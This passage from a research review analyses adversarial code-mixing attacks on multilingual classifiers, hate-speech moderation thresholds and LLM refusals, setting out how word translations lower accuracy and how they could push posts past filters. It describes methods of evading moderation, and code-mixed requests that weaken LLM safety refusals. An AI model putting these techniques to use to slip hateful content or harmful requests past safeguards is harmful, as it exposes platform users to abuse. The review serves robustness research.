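Bi-LSTM-CNN and mBERT are almost equally accurate without an attack. When two words are changed in each Hindi–English post, Bi-LSTM-CNN loses 37 points and mBERT loses 17, so their unattacked scores don't predict this difference.

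According to the abstract, the attack reduces F1 by nearly 51% on Bengali–English and 53% on Hindi–English. These percentages match the average loss in points across all five classifiers when the attack may change up to eight words, which is more than half of an average post. The relative decreases, calculated like Tan and Joty's success rates, would be about 57% and 60%. According to the conclusion, the attack succeeds while changing a very low percentage of words, but this fits the two-word limit much better than the eight-word limit used for the abstract's numbers.

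The paper's success rates are also hard to interpret, because its text and pseudocode define success differently. In the text, an attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's original prediction, but the pseudocode compares the prediction with the correct label, so a post that was misclassified from the start would count as a success. The results are consistent with the pseudocode. For mBERT on Hindi–English, the success rate and the remaining F1 add up to about 100% at every limit on replaced words. They are 27% and 72% with two words, and 50% and 48% with eight. If the results do follow the pseudocode, roughly 11 points of each success rate are errors that mBERT made without any attack.

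None of these numbers isolates the effect of translation, which the attack tries on a word only after two kinds of respelling have failed. The paper's ablation study only counts the vocabulary words that each kind of alteration can change. It doesn't remove one kind at a time, as ablation studies normally do, or count the predictions that each kind changes.

The printed outputs give a rough idea of how often translations appear. Across five classifiers and three limits, 8 of the 15 altered versions of a Hindi–English post contain a translated word, but only 1 of the 15 versions of a Bengali–English post does. These counts come from one post per language pair, so the proportions could be very different for other posts. A 2023 follow-up, *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words*, attacks classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa with the phonetic changes, so it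 doesn't fill this gap.

### Intents and slots in travel requests

In *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, Birshert and Artemova tested systems that perform both intent recognition and slot filling on each request. Intent recognition is an ordinary text classification task that assigns the request to a class, such as a search for flights. Slot filling labels individual words to find details, such as the departure city in "what are the flights from las vegas to ontario".

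They used a dataset with 4,978 training requests and 893 test requests in each of seven languages, and built systems on mBERT and XLM-R. Some systems were trained on all seven languages and others only on English. The attack goes through the words in random order and keeps a replacement if it doesn't lower the loss. It embeds only one language at a time. In the table, "phrase" means replacements taken from aligned human translations, and "word" means words translated separately.

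| Score | Training languages | No attack | Phrase | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent accuracy | All seven | 98% | 95% | 88% |
| Intent accuracy | English only | 92% | 80% | 77% |
| Slot F1 | All seven | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Slot F1 | English only | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Request entirely correct | All seven | 83% | 35% | 14% |
| Request entirely correct | English only | 60% | 10% | 5% |

Intent recognition is the part of this study closest to text classification, and it declined least. The systems trained on all seven languages still recognised most intents, and they lost only three points when the replacements came from human translations. The paper's abstract focuses on the larger fall in entirely correct requests.

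The share of requests that are entirely correct falls so sharply partly because one wrong slot makes the whole request wrong. If a request had four slots and the system got each one right independently 95% of the time, it would get all four right 81% of the time. At 70% per slot, that drops to 24%, and at 60% to 13%. This calculation treats F1 as the probability of getting a slot right, which is not exactly what it is. The 81% and 13% are close to the table's 83% and 14%, but the 24% is well below the table's 35%.

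The attack may also understate how vulnerable intent recognition is. One model handles both intent recognition and slot filling, and the attack uses that model's loss. If that loss combines the two tasks, as seems likely, the search may have kept replacements that caused slot errors and passed over others that would have changed the intent. An attack aimed only at intents could lower intent accuracy further.

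This study seems to use a fairer baseline than the XNLI experiments. The systems trained only on English got about 26% of requests entirely right on average across the seven test languages. The study measures the drop under attack from 60%, which is presumably their score on English requests. If it had used the average, the word-level attack would have appeared to lower their score by 21 points instead of 55.

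### Newer encoders

All these losses were measured on encoders that were current in 2021. *mmBERT* describes its models as an improved replacement for XLM-R, but their higher scores on standard XNLI don't show whether they would withstand Bumblebee, because standard XNLI has no sentences that mix languages.

Researchers have also tested newer models on mixed-language text without an adversarial search. As part of a 2026 study, Zeng and colleagues tested sentiment classification on English tweets into which a language model had mixed other languages, one at a time. With Chinese, Japanese, German or Spanish, the score of the small Qwen3 encoder fell from 72.1 to between 68.0 and 68.7. The score of e5-large-v2, an English encoder, fell from 74.0 to between 57.5 and 63.1.

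Accuracy losses in generative language models span a similar range. In 2025, Mohamed and colleagues replaced about 20% of the words in XNLI and two other tests with translations, choosing the words at random. The average accuracy of Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters fell from 70% to 67% or 68%. The accuracy of the version with 3 billion parameters fell from 54% to 43% with German translations and to 51% with Chinese ones.

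Training data can matter as much as the choice of encoder. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026) tested Hing-mBERT, a version of mBERT adapted to Hindi–English text. In one classification experiment, the model scored 0.73 on English and 0.56 on mixed text after training on English examples. After training on mixed examples, it scored 0.71 on English and 0.69 on mixed text.

*A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of 1,451 papers, still says that current models handle mixed-language input poorly, but the evidence it cites concerns ordinary mixed text. Such results are closest to Tan and Joty's random version, and they don't show how well a newer encoder would withstand an attack that searches for replacements. XLM-R large lost only a modest amount of accuracy to random replacement, but Bumblebee reduced its accuracy to 8%.

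### The main results side by side

Both scores in each row of this table are for the same classifier and task. Different rows often use different measures, and the starting scores in the XNLI and question-answering rows are averages over several languages.

| Attack | Classifier | What the score measures | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement, 14 embedded languages | XLM-R large | Accuracy on XNLI | 79.85% | 75.04% |
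| Bumblebee, 14 embedded languages | XLM-R large | Accuracy on XNLI | 79.85% | 8.18% |
| Filtered PolyGloss, 12 embedded languages | XLM-R large | Accuracy on XNLI | 81.10% | 28.28% |
| Filtered PolyGloss, 30 embedded languages | XLM-R large | Accuracy on XNLI | 80.60% | 8.76% |
| Bumblebee, question only | XLM-R large | Word overlap with the correct answer (F1) | 75.6 | 35.3 |
| AdvCodeMix, up to 8 words, mostly not isolated translations | mBERT | F1 for the sentiment of Hindi–English posts | 0.892 | 0.482 |
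| Word-level attack, 1 embedded language | mBERT and XLM-R, trained on seven languages | Accuracy on intents | 98% | 88% |
| Word-level attack, 1 embedded language | mBERT and XLM-R, trained on seven languages | F1 for slots | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Word-level attack, 1 embedded language | mBERT and XLM-R, trained on seven languages | Share of requests entirely correct | 83% | 14% |

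## Why do classifiers fail on mixed-language text?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these losses. A classifier may depend on words that appear in both sentences of a pair, or its encoder may place different languages in separate regions of its representation space. The encoder may also have seen too little text in some languages and scripts, or may split unfamiliar words into fragments that carry little meaning. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and few experiments have isolated their effects.

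### Words shared by two sentences

An entailment classifier can get many pairs right by matching words, because a hypothesis that repeats most of its premise often follows from it. Translating a word removes the match but keeps the meaning. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, Karthikeyan K and colleagues suggested this as the reason their models lost accuracy when the premise and hypothesis were in different languages.

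Tan and Joty repeated the test on XNLI. They left each sentence entirely in one language but randomly chose different languages for the premise and hypothesis, without searching for combinations that would cause errors. They compared three versions of XLM-R base:

| Training examples | Same language | Different languages | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 74.06% | 66.09% | 8.0 points |
| English and whole-sentence translations | 77.25% | 72.01% | 5.2 points |
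| English and artificially mixed sentences | 77.10% | 75.46% | 1.6 points |

Tan and Joty conclude that the first two versions probably rely heavily on shared words, while the version trained on mixed text may use features that depend less on the language. That is plausible, but the losses could have other causes. The version trained only on English still scored about twice as well as guessing, so it can't have needed matching words for most pairs. The mixed-text version's training included pairs that combine languages, so its small loss may be partly due to familiarity with the format.

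A classifier's weakness in one language could also explain some of the loss. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of pairs right in one language and 60% in another, and its accuracy on mixed pairs equals its accuracy in the weaker language. It would average 70% on same-language pairs and 60% on mixed pairs, even if it never matched words across a pair.

Reducing the reliance on shared words does not seem to be enough either. Attacking the version trained on mixed text directly with Bumblebee, using all 14 embedded languages, reduced its accuracy to 12.63%.

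Tan and Joty also cite their sample attacks, in which changing a few words turned contradiction into entailment. These samples are weak support for the explanation. In the three that they print first, the attack removed at most one word that the premise and hypothesis shared. And a classifier that treats shared words as a sign of entailment should predict entailment less often after losing them. In both samples where the prediction changed from contradiction to entailment, the attack had replaced an English negation, "no" or "never". A classifier that had learned to associate those English words with contradiction would make the same mistake. (In one of the two, the translation may also have lost the negation.)

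Shared words can't explain errors in sentiment analysis or in intent recognition for travel requests in the same way, because a review or request has no second sentence to match. Question answering is closer to entailment, since a model can match the question's words to words in the passage. Tan and Joty think their question-answering losses have the same cause as those in entailment.

Evidence from newer models is inconclusive. *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on entailment pairs in every combination of six languages and found no consistent loss from combining languages. However, only one model, Fanar-9B, did much better than guessing. It scored 65.1% on English pairs, between about 43% and 59% with an English premise and a hypothesis in another language,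 and 67.0% with a German premise and a French hypothesis. Google's Gemma-7B rose from 17.0% with two English sentences to 32.9% with an English premise and a Hindi hypothesis, but guessing would also give 32.9%. The sentences came from a few logical templates, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary text.

### Separate regions for each language

If an encoder gave a sentence and its translation the same vector, a classifier would treat them alike. Tan and Joty looked for differences between such vectors using t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. They trained XLM-R base on English entailment pairs, ran XNLI sentences through it one at a time, and plotted a vector for each from the layer just before the classifier's output.

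In XLM-R, sentences in Chinese, Hindi, Thai and Urdu formed distinct clusters. Tan and Joty concluded that the model represents languages in separate regions rather than in one shared space. After training on mixed-language text, the clusters were much less distinct.

A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence for this, because XLM-R base's vectors have 768 dimensions and no plane can preserve all the distances between them. t-SNE mainly preserves close neighbours, so the gaps between clusters may mean little, and the plot can change with the settings. A small but consistent difference between languages in a few dimensions could produce separate clusters, but a classifier could ignore those dimensions and use others that represent meaning.

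The plots also contain no mixed sentences, so they don't show where a half-English, half-Chinese sentence would fall. And the clusters don't match the attack results. When Bumblebee used one embedded language at a time against XLM-R base, accuracy averaged 48.8% for the four languages with distinct clusters and 49.8% for the other ten. Vietnamese, which Tan and Joty don't list among the distinct clusters, had the lowest accuracy of all.

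*Neither Here Nor There* has better evidence, because Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues compared the vectors without reducing them to a plane. They assembled 21,139 sentences in three versions: English, Hindi in Devanagari, and a Hindi–English mixture in Latin letters. Given one version, they used the vectors to look for its counterpart among 11 candidates. Guessing would find it 9% of the time. The results when searching from English were:

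| Encoder and layers | Finding the Hindi version | Finding the mixed version |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, last layer | 74.87% | 54.75% |
| mBERT, average over all layers | 59.35% | 58.77% |
| XLM-R base, last layer | 58.81% | 50.56% |
| XLM-R base, average over all layers | 68.61% | 67.77% |

In the last layer, both encoders matched English with Hindi more reliably than with text that is partly English. This supports the idea that mixed text has an unusual position. But the gap almost disappears when averaged over all layers, so a plot of the last layer may exaggerate the separation. Only the pure Hindi is in Devanagari, so the difference in script may also affect the comparison.

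*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar difference between layers in generative language models, which share representations across languages in their inner layers and become more language-specific in the later ones. Classifiers may differ in their last layers because they only have to produce a label, while generative models have to produce words in a particular language.

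Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, measured the position of mixed questions more directly. For each question, they compared the vector of the mixed version with those of a purely English version and a version purely in another language. They subtracted the second similarity from the first, so a positive score means that the mixed question is closer to English. They tested ten models on nine language pairs and scored the answers with F1:

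| Version of the question | Average position score | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 14.8 |
| Mixed, with English grammar | +0.246 | 11.3 |
| Mixed, with the other language's grammar | −0.320 | 8.7 |
| Other language only | – | 6.7 |

Questions closer to English tended to lose less F1. To test whether the position itself affected F1, the team moved the vectors of non-English words partway towards the average vector of the English words in the same question. This raised average F1 in all 13 models tested. The largest gain was from 15.80 to 17.53, compared with 16.07 when they moved the vectors in a random direction.

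That is stronger evidence than a plot, because the team changed the vectors and observed the effect on the answers. But the gains are small, and the task is recalling obscure facts, not classification. The mixed questions also scored higher on average than questions entirely in the other language. These models may work better in English, so that replacing English words lowers performance and adding them raises it. In their survey, Sheth and colleagues likewise report that foreign words in English text lower performance, while English words in text in other languages often raise it.

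### Too little text in a language

Tan and Joty compared XLM-R base's accuracy under attack with the amount of text in each embedded language that it had seen during pretraining. Here are 14 of the 19 languages:

| Embedded language | Accuracy under attack | Pretraining text (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 56.26% | 61.4 |
| Turkish | 55.76% | 20.9 |
| German | 55.42% | 66.6 |
| Russian | 54.33% | 278.0 |
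| Chinese | 52.17% | 46.9 |
| Indonesian | 50.91% | 148.3 |
| Afrikaans | 49.30% | 1.3 |
| French | 49.00% | 56.8 |
| Hindi | 48.62% | 20.2 |
| Urdu | 42.09% | 5.7 |
| Albanian | 40.13% | 5.4 |
| Swahili | 38.54% | 1.6 |
| Filipino | 36.96% | 3.1 |
| Vietnamese | 36.32% | 137.3 |

Accuracy averages 41.4% for the five languages with less than 10 GB of text and 51.4% for the 14 with at least 20 GB, so having very little data does seem to lower accuracy. Above 20 GB, however, accuracy is almost unrelated to the amount of text. For example, accuracy was higher for Turkish than for Russian, which had more than ten times as much text. Tan and Joty describe the accuracy for Indonesian as notably high, but it is the median of the 19 results.

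Afrikaans had the least pretraining text but still came close to French. Tan and Joty suggest that it benefits from the large amount of text in other Indo-European languages. Its close relatives Dutch, German and English are all well represented. *Call Larisa Ivanovna* also reports that models handled combinations of closely related languages better.

Vietnamese is the opposite exception, with plenty of text and the lowest accuracy. Tan and Joty point to its Latin letters, the small vocabulary it shares with English and its different adjective order. Adjective order can't fully explain the low accuracy, since French and Spanish adjectives also usually follow the noun. Bad translations are at least as likely a cause. Bumblebee sometimes cut Vietnamese words in half, and the halves could cause errors no matter how much Vietnamese the classifier was trained on.

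Translation quality is a problem for the whole comparison. Languages with little pretraining text usually also have worse translation systems, and Bumblebee uses XLM-R base's own vectors to align words, which are likely to be worse for those languages. Albanian and Filipino relied on machine translation. Results were still poor for Swahili and Urdu, which had professional translations, so translation systems can't explain all the poor results, but misalignment could have affected those two languages too.

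Tan and Joty found a similar pattern when they embedded four languages at once. Accuracy was 27.74% with Danish, German, Dutch and Swedish, and 12.53% with Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Vietnamese, although the second group had more than twice as much pretraining text. They suggest that structural similarity matters. But the second group includes the two languages that gave the lowest accuracy when used alone, so its accuracy would probably have been lower anyway.

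An earlier experiment suggests that word order helps an encoder connect two languages, though the experiment didn't test mixed sentences. Karthikeyan K and colleagues pretrained small two-language versions of BERT on ordinary text and on text with scrambled word order, then trained them on English entailment pairs. Full scrambling reduced accuracy in Spanish from 70.9% to 62.5%, and in Hindi from 59.6% to 43.1%.

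### Hindi in two scripts

Tan and Joty's Hindi script test avoids the problem of differing translations. They attacked English text with Hindi words in Devanagari, then converted all the candidate replacements into Latin letters and ran the attack again. XLM-R large's accuracy was 61.35% with Devanagari and 41.97% with Latin letters. The change of script also lowered accuracy by about 19 points for XLM-R base and Unicoder, and by about 14 points for mBERT.

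Since the candidates were the same words in both runs, this is the clearest evidence for any of the explanations. It also fits mBERT's part-of-speech results from 2019, which were much worse with Hindi in Latin letters. XLM-R's pretraining data included some Hindi in Latin letters, but not enough to prevent the loss.

The test doesn't show why writing Hindi in Latin letters makes the classifier perform worse. Encoders have usually been trained on less Hindi in Latin letters, the spelling varies, and some words look like English ones. The encoder may also split the words into different tokens.

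### Rare fragments

Encoders such as mBERT and XLM-R split text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be a single piece, while an unfamiliar one may need several. For example, an encoder might split the romanised Hindi word "maaraa" into "ma", "ara" and "a". Each of these pieces also appears in many unrelated words, so the encoder has to infer the meaning from a combination that was rare in its training data.

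This is a plausible reason for the loss with Latin letters, but Tan and Joty don't report how many pieces the replacement words were split into. Other studies provide only indirect evidence. Zeng and colleagues repaired an English encoder by adding vectors for Chinese words, so missing vocabulary had evidently been a problem. But a multilingual encoder already has pieces for Chinese, so the same repair might help it much less.

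Karthikeyan K and colleagues tested a related idea, that multilingual encoders connect languages through the word pieces that those languages share. They created a "Fake-English" by replacing every character of English text with a different one, so that it shared no pieces with any real language. They then pretrained models on pairs of languages and tested them on XNLI after training on entailment pairs in English or Fake-English:

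| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on Fake-English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% |

Sharing pieces across languages therefore added at most 1.4 points. This is consistent with the fragment explanation, because the models were trained on plenty of Fake-English and could learn its pieces well. In the same study, splitting text into single characters, the most extreme form of fragmentation, worked significantly worse than using word pieces. But those models were trained on characters throughout pretraining, whereas an attack puts a few fragmented words into an otherwise normal sentence.

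Vietnamese is a possible counterexample. XLM-R was pretrained on 137 GB of Vietnamese text, so it probably has single tokens for most common Vietnamese syllables, yet replacing words with Vietnamese translations reduced classifier performance the most.

A direct test would compare replacement words that the encoder keeps whole with words it splits into several pieces, in the same language and with equally good translations. It would also have to control for word frequency, since rare words tend to have more pieces.

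### Does failure under attack predict failure on real writing?

Tan and Joty's argument that accuracy under attack is a lower bound on accuracy with real mixed text is a form of worst-case analysis, and it is simple to state. Let c(x) be 1 if the classifier labels text x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let r be a mixed version of a test item that a real person would write, and X the set of versions that the attack may use. If r belongs to X, then

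$$\min_{x_c \in X} c(x_c) \leq c(r)$$

because the worst version in the set can't be better than any other version in it. Averaging over all the test items gives a lower bound on real accuracy.

The bound can fail if the search misses the worst version or if r lies outside X. If a translation changes the correct label, it unfairly lowers accuracy under attack, so the bound still holds but is less informative. A correct bound can also be too low to be useful. For example, XLM-R large's 8% under Bumblebee is far below what guessing would score on real mixed pairs. The results with one embedded language are more useful.

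Tan and Joty admit that their attacks don't learn mixing patterns from real data or account for influences such as the prestige of each language. Real mixing follows fairly strict patterns. In Sterner and Teufel's *Code-Switching and Syntax* (2025), a program given only syntactic information distinguished real mixed sentences from minimally altered ones as well as bilingual people did, and what it had learned also worked on new language pairs. An attack that largely ignores these patterns will therefore try many sentences that nobody would write.

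More natural text isn't always easier for a model. Winata and colleagues found that language models did better on mixed-language questions with English grammar, the kind that native speakers had rated least natural. Park and colleagues' F1 scores show the same difference. Tan and Joty's attacks keep English grammar, so their set X leaves out some of the harder sentences that people write. This omission probably doesn't matter when an attack has reduced accuracy to 8%, but for a classifier that withstands the attack well, the supposed lower bound could be too high.

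The amount of mixing matters too. Winata and colleagues measured an average loss of about 11% on mixed questions, and the loss tended to be smaller when questions were more densely mixed. According to *Phrase-Localized Language-Contrastive Guidance* (2026), a paper on speech synthesis, single-word insertions are the most common kind of mixing in natural speech. A benchmark of heavily mixed sentences could therefore give the wrong impression of how a model handles ordinary mixed sentences.

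Studies disagree about how realistic machine-written mixed-language text is. *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* (2025) cites an analysis which found that such text largely followed natural patterns but sometimes repeated a word in both languages. Sheth and colleagues cite human evaluations that found only 60–65% of it acceptable. Mazumder and Anil warn that existing quality metrics are unreliable on mixed text, so automatic scores can't resolve the disagreement.

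Tan and Joty also have a more modest hypothesis, that a model which withstands these attacks should handle real mixed-language text better. This could be true even if the lower bound does not hold. They support it with earlier work on English, in which a system built to withstand altered word endings also handled dialect better.

Some recent results suggest that findings from artificially mixed text can carry over to real mixed-language text. Park and colleagues developed their adjustment to word vectors on machine-written questions, then applied it to human-written conversations that mix English with Indonesian or Hausa. Average accuracy across four models rose by 2.58 points. In the speech study, three versions of a system ranked in the same order on artificial text and on transcripts of real Korean–English conversations. But neither study used an adversarial search, which deliberately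 selects unusual sentences.

Birshert and Artemova had the same problem in 2021. They thought that training on artificial mixtures would probably help with real requests, but called this "only a hypothesis" because they had no real mixed dialogues to test it on. Labelled social media posts do exist for Hindi–English sentiment analysis, so researchers could attack several classifiers with translations alone, test the same classifiers on real posts, and check whether those that best withstand the attack also make the fewest errors on the posts.

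## Do the attacks work on content moderation and large language models?

The original tests of the 2021 attacks did not include a moderation system. The closest evidence is a 2026 study that compared how a moderation system handled hateful and harmless English texts and versions of them in mixed Tamil and English. The system let very few of the mixed hateful texts through, but it sent many more harmless texts to human review and wrongly flagged more of them than it did in English. Researchers have measured the accuracy of large language models used as classifiers on ordinary mixed text, but little can be inferred from that about how the models would perform against a determined attacker.

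### From a benchmark to a moderation decision

Unlike a researcher running a benchmark, someone posting on a platform may see only whether the post appears. The platform may also suspend the account after failed attempts. The post must still make sense to its readers, so the XNLI results with one embedded language are more relevant here than those with 14.

A moderation system can also do more than accept or reject. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, model a system with three possible decisions. A classifier gives each post x a score s(x) between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be hateful, and two thresholds turn the score into a decision:

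$$\text{decision}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s(x) < \tau_{\text{low}} \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s(x) > \tau_{\text{high}} \\ \text{human review} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.80, and a harmless post scores 0.08. The writer replaces one word with a translation, and the score rises to 0.13. The classifier still gives "harmless" a probability of 87%, so an accuracy test would record no error. But the score is now above 0.10, so the post has to wait for a moderator.

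The same thresholds make evasion harder than it appears in a benchmark. If an attack lowers the score of a hateful post from 0.90 to 0.45, the top label changes and a benchmark counts the attack as a success, but this system still sends the post to a person. To get the post published without review, the attack has to push the score below 0.10. Review may still fail if the moderator can't read one of the languages.

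### Building the Tamil–English pairs

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues took texts from HateBenchSet, a collection of 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups, in which people have labelled each text as hateful or not. They made a mixed Tamil–English version and a Tamil-only version of each text and kept its original label. The mixed versions contain Tamil words in Latin letters and non-standard spellings.

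In *CodeMixBench*, Yang and Chai (2025) followed another project's public code for mixing languages. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo replace words or phrases in a sentence with the matching parts of its translation. They discarded the result if a multilingual encoder gave any two of the sentence, its translation and the mixture a similarity below 0.8.

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues checked 500 random pairs by hand. They removed about 1,000 candidates in all, roughly a quarter of those generated, so at least half of the removals must have been based on something other than that check. This left 3,017 test texts, each in three versions. They acknowledge that the filtering may have removed the noisiest cases and that some changes of meaning may remain.

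The main classifier was mBERT, which they trained only on the English texts. They used 738 other English texts to choose the thresholds that gave the lowest review rate while allowing at most 5% of hateful texts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. These thresholds were 0.031 and 0.80. With the lower threshold, the classifier must give a text a probability of about 97% of being harmless before the system allows it. The upper threshold was the smallest value they tried, and wrong flags were still under the 10% limit, so a lower value might have reduced the review rate further.

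### Missed hate and wrong flags

With the thresholds fixed, the system made different decisions on the original and mixed versions of 26.5% of the texts. The overall review rate rose from 13.8% to 29.7%. The share of hateful texts that the system allowed fell from 4.0% to 1.1%, but the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%, slightly above the limit.

The paper also gives, for each label, the share of texts that moved from one decision to another. Combining these shares with the error rates gives approximate figures for all three decisions:

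| Texts | Allowed | Sent to review | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, English | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| Harmless, mixed | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Hateful, English | 4% | 11% | 85% |
| Hateful, mixed | 1% | 19% | 80% |

Most of the changed decisions were on harmless texts. By the same calculation, about 32% of harmless texts got a stricter decision after mixing and under 3% a milder one. Among hateful texts, 8% got a stricter decision and 10% a milder one, but nearly all of the milder decisions were moves from a flag to human review. Of the hateful texts the system had flagged in English, it allowed only 0.3% after mixing.

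Mixing in Tamil therefore works poorly against this particular system. The strict lower threshold probably explains much of this, because unfamiliar words seem to make the classifier less certain, and texts with uncertain scores are sent to review. A system with a single threshold at 0.5 doesn't send uncertain texts to review, so it might let more hateful texts through.

The study also used only one mixed version of each text and did not search for a damaging one, so it doesn't show how well the system would withstand PolyGloss or Bumblebee.

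Some individual changes are large. The system allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" but flagged "Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous", in which "oru" is Tamil for "a". The score must have risen from below 0.031 to above 0.80. (The researchers lightly abbreviated their examples, so the full mixed text may have differed more.) The system also sent "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim" to review but flagged the mixed version, in which the only English words left were "Muslim" and "problem", and the Tamil "illa" negated "problem". A classifier that relied mostly on the English words would process this as a religious group next to "problem". This is a guess about one example, but it would explain how a translation that keeps the meaning can raise a harmless sentence's score.

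The system changed its decision on 55.7% of texts written entirely in Tamil and sent 63.7% to review, but it wrongly flagged only 6.0% of the harmless ones, about the same rate as in English. The classifier seems to have been unsure about Tamil in general, but it was more often confidently wrong about the mixed texts.

The size of the problem also depends on the classifier. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tried two others, HateBERT and MetaHateBERT, without training them on this data:

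| Classifier | Changed decisions | Wrong flags, English → mixed | Review rate, English → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 26.5% | 6.9% → 10.4% | 13.8% → 29.7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 60.8% | 2.9% → 43.6% | 46.3% → 44.3% |
| HateBERT | 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

HateBERT's decisions never changed because the system sent every text to review, so a low rate of changed decisions alone does not show that a system works. With MetaHateBERT, the review rate barely changed while wrong flags rose fifteenfold, so a platform that monitored only its moderators' workload would have missed the increase.

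All three classifiers are related to BERT, and the study covers one language pair. HateBenchSet comes from a project on hate speech written by language models, so neither the English nor the mixed texts represent what people post. Mixing languages made the classifiers stricter with harmless text, but the direction of this effect could differ on a real platform or with a newer model.

### What wrong flags cost people who mix languages

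About half of the test texts seem to have been hateful, which is far more than one would expect on most platforms. With fewer hateful posts, wrong flags matter more. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 posts are hateful and the error rates are those of the mBERT system:

| | All posts in English | All posts mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless posts flagged | about 680 | about 1,020 |
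| Harmless posts sent to review | about 1,600 | about 3,900 |

Mixing languages lets six fewer hateful posts through unseen, but it also causes about 340 more wrong flags and 2,300 more holds of harmless posts for review. A real platform would set its thresholds for its own posts and would probably not accept error rates this high even in English. But if it set them on English posts alone, as in the study, most of the extra errors would affect people who write in two languages.

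Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues name extra scrutiny and delay as risks for communities that often mix languages. A wrongly flagged post may disappear, and a reply held for review may appear after the conversation has ended. The researchers did not measure either risk, because their data contains texts but no users. They also have no figures on how quickly or accurately moderators would decide the extra cases.

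Reducing wrong flags can add to the delays by sending more texts to review. The researchers tried a rule that sends a text to review whenever the system makes different decisions on its English and mixed versions. This cut wrong flags on mixed texts from 10.4% to 4.6% and missed hate from 1.1% to 0.3%, but raised the review rate from 29.7% to 35.5%. A rule that instead sent every low-confidence text to review cut wrong flags to 3.2% and raised the review rate to 41.7%. To use the first rule, a platform would also have to translate every mixed post into English.

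### Translating only the most toxic words

Unlike a moderation classifier, a language model that answers requests has to recognise a harmful request and refuse it. In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) studied three small open models and found that translating only the most toxic words of an English request had less effect than natural code-mixing.

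The two kinds of request differed in grammar as well as in the number of translated words. The natural mixtures used the other language's grammar, while the requests with a few translated words kept English grammar, so grammar may account for part of the difference. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which answers were harmful. The finding is about the answers a model writes, and a classifier that only labels the same text might behave differently.

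Even so, the result suggests that a test that replaces only the words that look most important could underestimate how much ordinary bilingual writing affects a model. This is another reason to doubt that accuracy under a word-by-word attack is a safe lower bound for accuracy on real mixed-language text.

### Language models as classifiers of mixed text

Developers can also use a large language model as the classifier, by describing the labels in a prompt and asking for one of them. Yang and Chai tested OpenAI models in this way on existing sentiment datasets in seven language pairs. Each prompt included one worked example. The accuracies were:

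| Languages mixed with English | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 53.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Nepali | 36.1% | 70.3% | 71.7% |
| Hindi | 33.8% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| Marathi | 32.2% | 69.5% | 60.6% |
| Spanish | 46.2% | 57.2% | 50.9% |
| Tamil | 38.7% | 55.1% | 47.7% |
| Malayalam | 37.8% | 31.8% | 32.1% |
| Average | 39.7% | 60.1% | 57.6% |

These scores are low, but it isn't clear how much of the difficulty comes from mixing languages, because the sentiment datasets have no single-language versions of the same posts for comparison. The two newer models also did far worse on the Spanish–English posts than on the Nepali–English ones, even though Spanish is much more common than Nepali in web text. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, GPT-4o did better on Spanish–English (86.3%) than on Nepali–English (76.7%), as expected, and scored 85.6% on an English-only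 sample. The sentiment datasets probably differ in how hard their posts are and how consistently people labelled them.

How developers tune a model to follow instructions also seems to matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a close relative of GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged 54.7%, 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had the best score of all four models on Malayalam–English. Knowledge of the languages alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between such similar models.

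Several studies suggest that a smaller model trained for the task can do better than a prompted large one. Sheth and colleagues cite earlier work with this result across mixed-language tasks. *Small Wins Big* (2026) also found that smaller trained models did better at detecting sarcasm in Hindi–English text. It compared them with open large models from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families, which were prompted to answer only "Sarcastic" or "Non-Sarcastic". A moderation system that used such a prompt would have no score to compare with its thresholds, so it would need another way to decide which posts a person should see.

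In the six-model test by Abdaljalil and colleagues, too many entailment scores were near chance to support firm conclusions. Mohamed and colleagues ran more useful experiments, which include the same items in English. In one condition they replaced random words, and in another they replaced only nouns, at points where the grammar of both languages allows a switch. Average accuracy over XNLI and two other tasks fell from 70% to 66–67% for the largest Llama model (70 billion parameters) and from 69% to 65–66% for the largest Qwen model (72 billion). For both models, replacing nouns lowered accuracy slightly more than replacing random words.

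Adding English nouns to Arabic text, by contrast, raised the accuracy of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model from 35% to 48%. The Tamil study is consistent with this, since the moderation system changed fewer decisions on mixed texts than on texts entirely in Tamil.

Mohamed and colleagues also drew nouns from several languages at once, on a set of multiple-choice questions:

| Embedded languages | Llama, 70 billion | Qwen, 72 billion |
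|---|---|---|
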